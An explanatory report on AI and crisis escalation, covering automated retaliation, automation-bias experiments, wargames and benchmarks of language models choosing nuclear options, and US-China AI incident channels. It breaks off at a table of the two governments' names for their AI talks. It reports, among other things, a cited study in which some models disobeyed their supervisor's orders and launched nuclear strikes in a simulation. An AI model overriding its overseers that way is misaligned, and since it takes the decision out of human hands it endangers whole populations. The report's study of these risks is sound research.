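Kennedy described the decision in a December 1962 interview (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*). About 15 people worked through the options for five or six days and often changed their minds. Kennedy thought that if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, they probably would not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". They settled on a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine, partly because it was a small first step that left room for stronger ones.

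This is a president's account of his own success, and it does not prove that a faster decision would have led to war. It is still valuable evidence, because few leaders have described so directly what the extra days changed.

Messages moved slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. Reports from Navy surveillance aircraft took hours to reach the White House, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 26 October, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warning that if war broke out "it would not be in our power to stop it". The letter arrived at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy's translation, preserved in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is dated 7 p.m. Two hours and 17 minutes had passed before the letter set off for Washington, more than four times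 the longest missile flight in the table.

Delivering messages faster would not have solved everything. The US State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that the leaders struggled to understand each other's intentions despite, and perhaps because of, a flurry of messages.

### The fear of being slower

Governments can see the danger of handing decisions to machines, but they also fear what happens if a rival does so first. When machines react to each other every few seconds, a disturbance can double in about a minute, and a commander who waits for approval may lose their forces before it arrives.

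The choice depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra loss from waiting during a real attack, and W the harm from responding to a false alarm. An automatic response does less harm on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × W

A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles usually passes this test, because waiting could mean losing the ship and a false alarm may waste only ammunition. Automatically firing back at another country's fleet is harder to justify, because a mistake could start a war. Even if the alarm is 90 percent likely to be real, automatic fire is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake is less than nine times the loss from waiting, and a war could easily do more harm than the loss of nine ships.

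Those who write the firing rule may weigh L and W differently. A navy is responsible for its ships and will count L in full, while most of W would fall on other people. A rival's automation also raises L, because the rival can then exploit every second of delay. Each side therefore has more reason to automate if the other does.

The same fear can affect plans for using nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains that a government might expect to lose a fast conventional war before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch them as soon as it received a warning, or authorise officers in advance to launch without further orders. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that automated nuclear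 decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Governments also delegate decisions because they expect to lose contact with their forces. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can't do so once an enemy jams its radio link. Nuclear powers similarly fear a first strike that kills their leaders before they can order retaliation.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to deal with this fear. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

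1. Someone activated the system.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would also fire communication rockets to spread the launch order. Experts disagree about exactly how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. It may still be active in some form.

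Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the official in the bunker still had a choice. It also required both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with Moscow, so a cyber-attack that cut off Moscow would not have been enough on its own. But an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure could have met both conditions, and the official would have had little way to find out what had happened.

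A system that ensures retaliation even if the capital is destroyed may well make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusts it has less reason to act on an uncertain warning. Some American writers want the United States to build its own version. The benefit depends on leaders using the extra time, and on the system never mistaking an accident for a war.

### A threat that nobody can call back

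Automation could also make threats more believable. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A computer programmed to launch nuclear weapons could have the same effect, since it would launch even if doing so were suicidal.

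Schwartz and Horowitz warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that a state such as Russia might use an automated threat to protect a conquest. Perimeter was meant for defence, but such a threat could also keep NATO from helping a country that Russia had invaded. The evidence comes from their January 2026 study, *Delegating Destruction*.

British respondents in the study considered a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had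 confirmed the order.

The table shows how people reacted to the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control.

| Respondents | Estimated chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO attacks | Support for attacking anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
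| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference, about 39 percent in both versions | 9 percentage points lower |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed attacking under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the ordinary one. Overall support for attacking was still between 42 and 47 percent. People also put the chance of an accidental Russian launch about 13 points higher when a computer was in charge. The second experiment's result may have been weaker because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

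The members of Parliament were more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear strike was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify retreat to voters when a machine was involved. The August article says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The first experiment supported both findings, but the other two each clearly supported only one.

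A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the system was switched on and that nobody could override it. In the experiment's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed the order, which removed most of this doubt. The experiment also measured how people respond to such a threat, so it does not show that any leader would want to make one.

A threat to launch automatically is strong because no one can call it off, but this is also its main danger in a crisis. If Russia's sensors wrongly registered an exercise as an attack, a call to Moscow would achieve nothing unless someone there could stop the launch. If two governments both made such threats, neither could back down to avoid a war.

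### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can recognise a mistake in time. Experiments on automation bias test this by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person judged ten aircraft, usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Even in practice rounds with no time limit, people got only 53 percent right, barely better than guessing.

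People with a little experience and knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. They had a 25 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving it, compared with 20 percent for those with the least experience and knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where careful looking could reveal the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was correct. When the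 AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the description mentioned extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was unfinished. Among the public, the description of testing made almost no difference. Training is a plausible explanation for this gap, but the cadets were better at the task from the start, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues found the gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores.

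People can make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the number of trials suggests it includes cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. A clearer example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

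None of these people faced an actual attack, and they judged pictures of aircraft rather than a stream of recommendations from a system they used every day. Real operators would have more training but also more to fear. Even a 92 percent chance of resisting one piece of bad advice may not be enough. An operator who received ten such pieces and judged each independently would have about a 57 percent chance of following at least one.

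### The case that leaders still have time

Political decisions can be slow even when the fighting is fast. Two drone swarms might destroy each other in seconds, but their governments could spend days deciding how to respond. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump had time to order an air strike and then cancel it.

Leaders can also refuse an ally's demand. On 26 October 1962 the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, privately urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear first strike if the United States invaded Cuba, according to the JFK Library. But that same day Khrushchev offered Kennedy a deal to remove the missiles. The United States did not invade, so Khrushchev never had to give Castro a final answer.

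Horowitz argues that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation and that militaries want weapons they can trust. Both are reasons not to automate nuclear launches, despite the bargaining advantage. There are technical barriers too. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no data from nuclear wars to train an AI system on, and that such a system would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. Several nuclear powers have also publicly committed to human control, though Russia has not.

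AI could even give leaders more time to deliberate. In the missile example, if software cut the checking from eight minutes to two, the leader would have 23 minutes instead of 17 to decide during a 30-minute flight, and three minutes instead of none during a 10-minute flight. Horowitz suggests that this could allow slower and more careful thought. Officials would lose the extra time if they distrusted the software and checked everything again, but trusting it too much would be dangerous.

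Militaries may also use the saved time to speed up operations rather than to deliberate longer. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, during the war with Iran, Maven gave senior American commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to produce. The most visible result was a faster campaign, though commanders may also have considered some strikes more carefully than before.

### When each side is right

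Leaders have more time to decide if their country could still retaliate after a first strike, which strategists call a second-strike capability. If its submarines would survive, a leader who receives an uncertain warning can wait until the missiles land or fail to appear, so the 10 to 30 minutes in the table are no longer a deadline. If the country expects to lose its weapons or its leaders, waiting looks like giving up the chance to retaliate. Horowitz therefore expects countries that are confident in their second-strike forces to avoid the most dangerous uses of AI, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting.

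AI could weaken that confidence by helping a rival track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. A launcher can move while a missile is on its way, and drones searching for submarines have limited power and communicate poorly underwater. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire.

Below the nuclear level, if the first clash stays small without orders from above, leaders have time to make decisions. Suppose two patrol drones destroy each other and every larger weapon still needs political approval. Each government has lost a drone and can take a week to investigate. But if the loss triggers automatic fire from nearby ships, and the ships' losses trigger strikes on coastal bases, leaders may not learn about the drones until the bases have been hit.

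A government could test its own forces in an exercise by simulating a small clash, cutting off their contact with the capital for an hour, and recording how far the fighting spreads under standing orders and automatic rules.

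## How people and AI models behave in simulated crises

Researchers study how AI changes a crisis by running wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. In some games, people face a rival that uses AI, and in others, language models make the decisions.

The best-known results look contradictory. In one series of games between language models, at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of games. In a much larger test, models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of their answers. Both tests included GPT-5.2.

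Aggression by a model deciding alone is also easy to confuse with the danger in a flash war, which is that models reacting to each other escalate further than each would by itself. A model could act with restraint in a quiet situation and still overreact to every move by a rival.

### People facing a rival that uses AI

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an early wargame on this subject. Players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems, and some changed these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND called the work exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

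Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution and her colleagues ran crisis games with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some players had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Knowing about this vulnerability encouraged players to automate launches or delegate launch authority to lower-ranking officers, but it did not push them into using nuclear weapons first. The same fear of losing control lay behind the Soviet Union's Perimeter system.

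CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment from early 2023 with 29 players, all of whom had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave only one group an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. Purple followed a script and escalated in every round, whatever the players did.

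The two groups chose similarly forceful responses at first, and their estimates of the nuclear risk never differed significantly. In the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's airfields, radars and satellites, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do hit back harder with conventional weapons than players who did. They argued that a stronger response would make up for their lack of information.

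CSIS sees the results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment compared known AI with unknown AI. Testing the broader claim would require a group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS suggests for future work. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed small or moderate effects.

### Language models deciding alone

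*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of single decisions. It asked eight American and Chinese models to advise a government in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises or conflicts. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then gave each version to each model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

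Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its crisis answers, and Claude never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

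Models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others, so an official who asked only once might not learn how uncertain the advice was. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

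*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) examined what makes a model more likely to favour military intervention. It used five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and a humanitarian intervention. Each scenario had seven facts that could be high or low, which made 128 versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated each version 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

The average score across the 64,000 answers was 35. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10. Military deaths, economic damage and civilian deaths each had a smaller effect, and civilian deaths had the smallest.

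These results suggest how one system's error could affect another's advice. If a forecasting program gave the model an estimate of at least 70 percent for the chance of victory when the true chance was 30 percent or less, that error alone would raise the score by about 23 points.

The language a model reasons in can change its decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a game between two invented countries. Only one country had nuclear weapons, and using them would win the game immediately with no retaliation.

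When that country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, telling the model to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese resulted in 37 percent. Each figure comes from 30 runs. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

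Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move, so the launch rates are a poor guide to behavior in a real crisis. The large swings are more worrying, because two allies could give the same model the same facts and get opposite advice if one works in English and the other in Japanese.

### Language models playing each other

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of interacting models. In each simulation, the same language model ran eight invented countries, which dealt with each other for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyber-attack.

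All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained using people's ratings of model answers, escalated most. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that violent actions were rarer than peaceful ones. It also cites a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes in a simulation.

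The 95 percent figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

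In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on or near a battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a much larger nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Eight of the available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one. Models sometimes reduced the violence without offering the other side anything.

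Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear moves, including threats, and after 18 percent of those that involved tactical use or worse. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a shorter account of the study, wrongly applies the 25 percent figure to tactical use.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every such game and won six of eight against other models. It was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

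*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, and worst by doing nothing while someone else attacks. Everyone does better if all stay at peace than if all attack. Four models played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320.

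| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

When players know that round ten is the last, they have a reason to attack in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. If both expect an attack in round ten, each has a reason to attack in round nine, and so on back to the start. Some models wrote out this reasoning before attacking. The same reasoning may also help explain why deadlines mattered in Payne's games.

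### Does interaction add escalation?

The evidence that interaction itself makes models more aggressive is still weak. Nearly all the wars in Chupilkin's basic two-player version began before either player had seen the other act. Players may have attacked because they feared an attack, but they were not responding to one. The game also ended at the first attack, so it could not show retaliation building up.

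Adding a third player increases the chance of war even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If each player has a 41 percent chance of attacking, two players produce a war 65 percent of the time and three produce one 79 percent of the time. The three-player figure is close to the 81.3 percent that Chupilkin found. But Claude Sonnet started no wars in 20 two-player games, while 6 of its 20 three-player games ended in war, so adding a third player probably did change Claude Sonnet's behaviour.

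The number of first-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when players could send messages. The messages themselves could not have prevented these attacks, because players saw them only after the round was over. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made the models more willing to wait.

Payne's games allow more back-and-forth, and the outcome varied with the opponent. In a scenario about protecting an ally, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Against Claude, the same scenario reached nuclear use within 19 turns. Claude was responsible for that use, since GPT-5.2 never went beyond a nuclear demonstration in this scenario. Each result comes from a single game, and another run could have ended differently.

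A better experiment would compare an opponent that reacts with one that cannot:

1. Model B plays an opponent that never escalates, and the researchers record B's moves.
2. Model A plays against that recording.
3. A and B play each other live.

If A escalates further against the live opponent than against the recording, B's reactions to A caused the difference. Researchers would need to repeat all three steps many times, because the same model can make different choices in the same situation.

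They could also make one side's move more severe at random and measure how much more severe the other side's next move becomes, to estimate the response factor in Richardson's model of action and reaction. Payne's games already include something similar. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an "accident" that made it one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended. Comparing the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move when the same choice had no accident would help to isolate its reaction. The estimate would be rough because there were only 46 accidents.

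Tests of single decisions cannot answer this question, because nobody reacts to the model's answer. CSIS's scripted game has the same limitation for people. Rivera's simulation included reactions, but it had no comparison in which countries ignored each other's actions.

### How the rules affect the results

The results for GPT-5.2 show how much depends on the design of the simulation.

| Simulation | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
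|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country until a fixed final turn | Every game |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |

A longer game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons, so a rate per answer can't be compared directly with a rate per game. But length does not explain the whole gap. Payne's games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 20 percent of such games, not all of them.

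Payne's rules rewarded force, because the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that held back while its rival escalated would usually lose territory. In a real crisis, the same restraint might win support from allies or give the rival a reason to stop.

An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the simulated accidents could only make a move more severe. Such accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action. Payne's paper discloses this, but it also describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to reach that level, which the model never chose. Accidents could also turn nuclear posturing into a strike, so they may have raised the 95 percent figure.

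In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, got a different result with looser rules. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

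They ran each version only a few times, so the result is promising but not firm. It fits Touchent's results, since the prompt there told the models that their leaders expected them to win. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether players are given a goal or choose their own, and whether they pick moves from a menu or write free text. This would show how much of the escalation comes from the rules.

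Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect instead that models fail to de-escalate because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Their doubts usually stay private, so models may never learn from them.

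Payne's paper answers part of this objection. Each model played both countries, and the three models behaved very differently even though they had the same background information, so the Cold War setting did not force one kind of behaviour. But Payne's design cannot rule out the influence of the one-sided literature that all three may have learned from, or of the game's rules, which rewarded escalation.

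Models may also recall history when they should be responding to the game. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model in a nuclear crisis might similarly follow a familiar Cold War story.

The lack of real stakes is harder to fix. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model inside a real command system might also refuse, or it might treat a real crisis as another exercise. Refusals were rare in Jensen's test, even though the scenarios named real countries.

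"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The concern is that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often. Tests that ask a model for a single answer are therefore more relevant than they first appear, because an official may ask for only one recommendation.

### How models compare with people

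Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models are evidence about the models, not about how people would fight. That is a good reason not to use such games to predict a human war, but a weaker objection to using them to study how AI systems would behave if governments relied on them. Judging whether those systems make a crisis more dangerous still requires comparing them with the people they would advise or replace.

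*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of 214 national security experts with those of players simulated by AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models often agreed on the general approach, but the models' responses could be more aggressive and changed significantly with the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their responses. A model that cannot simulate such different people may poorly predict how a foreign leader will react.

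In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as groups of business students. Three of the four exercises were about international tensions, and the fourth was about a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 percent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

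Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' explanations for their choices were mostly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk. Cooperative language is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is calming a crisis, so officials should look at the actions it recommends. The students were not experienced officials, so a model that chooses differently from them is not necessarily wrong.

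Many other studies have no human comparison. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts often disagree strongly, so a useful baseline would need answers from a wide range of people, which they recommend collecting. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested models in a bargaining game over Greenland, also suggests having policy students or experts play the same game.

Wargames that include both people and AI models could test how people respond to a model. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a research institute at George Mason University, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced a Russian side run by ChatGPT. Comparing them with a second group facing a human Russian team would show whether the model changed the officers' decisions. People in wargames also know that nobody will die, so even a good comparison group would not fully reproduce a real crisis.

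Payne acknowledges that the models soon go out of date. Results for one version may not predict how the same company's next model will behave. In Chupilkin's 2025 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least inclined to intervene and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most inclined. In the 2026 games, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most warlike and Anthropic's Sonnet the least. The two experiments used different tasks, which may explain some of the reversal. An armed force would still need to test the exact version it uses, with its own instructions and data, and repeat the tests after every update.

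### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Some of the tendency to escalate is easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of Rivera's simulation with a small model from Mistral. They tried lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

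| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The most effective change was to ask the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. This also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare, with about six across the ten original simulations. Warning the model about the dangers of escalation had much less effect.

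Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that researchers should not treat a model's default behaviour as fixed. But they tested one small model, with ten runs for each change, and the countries still escalated over the 14 days. On the last day, the average escalation score was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 11.1 without it.

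Lower temperature may not help every model. It makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which is safer only if that answer is restrained. Touchent's five most aggressive models would probably still launch, since they did so in most runs.

Elbaum and Panter also gave the same instructions to all eight countries. A real government can restrain only its own model and may not know what instructions its rival uses. In Payne's games without deadlines, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took advantage of its restraint.

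## Hotlines and channels for reporting AI incidents

A government can control its own AI systems but not its rival's. If one of its own systems launches an attack that nobody ordered, the government has to convince its rival of that, and a crisis channel gives it a way to try. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel for AI incidents. Over the next two months, their public statements did not set out rules for the channel or indicate that it was working.

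### How the Washington–Moscow line worked

The best-known crisis channel grew out of the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's letters took more than two hours to leave the American embassy in Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The link carried typed text, though films show a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Text was slower than speech, but it left a record and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

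The hotline between Washington and Moscow was for heads of government, although the American terminal was in the Pentagon. The two governments first used it in a crisis in June 1967, on the first morning of the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the Pentagon had to patch the Soviet premier's message through to the White House because nobody had planned for the president to use the line there.

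Operators encrypted each message with a single-use paper tape of random characters. The receiving side needed a matching tape, which the sender's embassy delivered by hand. If a message decoded into readable text, it had almost certainly come from someone who held the right tape. Operators also sent test messages every hour, so both capitals knew the line worked. The machines could send a message in minutes, but translating it and agreeing on a reply took longer.

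Encryption shows who sent a message, but not whether it is true. On the fourth day of the 1967 war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. American carriers launched aircraft towards it, which Moscow could have mistaken for the United States joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate. Soviet ships nearby could see whether the aircraft attacked anyone, so Moscow did not have to rely on Johnson's word alone.

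The two countries later added a channel for routine business, which may be a better model for AI incidents. Since 1988 their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock, have exchanged notices in standard formats about matters such as missile tests. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used this channel in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny that it had interfered.

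Routine messages give staff practice before a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but they have often failed to use them in crises. In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who could discuss the collision, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

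Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had tried its hotlines to Beijing, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, China suspended several military channels to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

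The two presidents agreed to restore the military channels at their November 2023 summit. In a Carnegie Endowment (2023) commentary on that summit, Isaac Kardon still warned that another incident like the EP-3 collision would be "nearly impossible to deescalate" because the two countries' positions on the surrounding sea and airspace had hardened. Around the autumn 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, Hegseth confirmed that military channels were reopening, according to Particle News' *US and China agree to one year trade truce*. Because these channels need reopening every few years, they are a weak basis for handling an emergency.

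These failures were mainly political and had little to do with technology. A Chinese officer who picks up the phone may have no authority to say anything until political leaders agree on an answer. Beijing has also withdrawn contact to show displeasure, so a line is most likely to close when relations are worst.

Calls between the US and Chinese militaries have sometimes worked. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that none was coming. The two generals had known each other for years, which probably helped.

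An unanswered call can make a crisis worse, because the caller will try to interpret the silence. Suppose government B thinks there is an even chance that government A ordered an attack, and that a guilty A would fail to answer within an hour 80 percent of the time. If A does not answer within an hour, B's estimate rises to only 62 percent if an innocent A would miss half of its calls anyway, but to 94 percent if it would miss just one in 20. A reliable line therefore needs a backup, since B could mistake silence caused by a power cut for a sign of guilt.

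### What the two governments agreed in September

The United States and China began formal discussions on AI after their 2023 summit and held a round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to resume the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents began as a proposal that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent kept the dispute over American limits on chip exports out of the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during wider economic and trade consultations.

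Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments published short texts on the outcome. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
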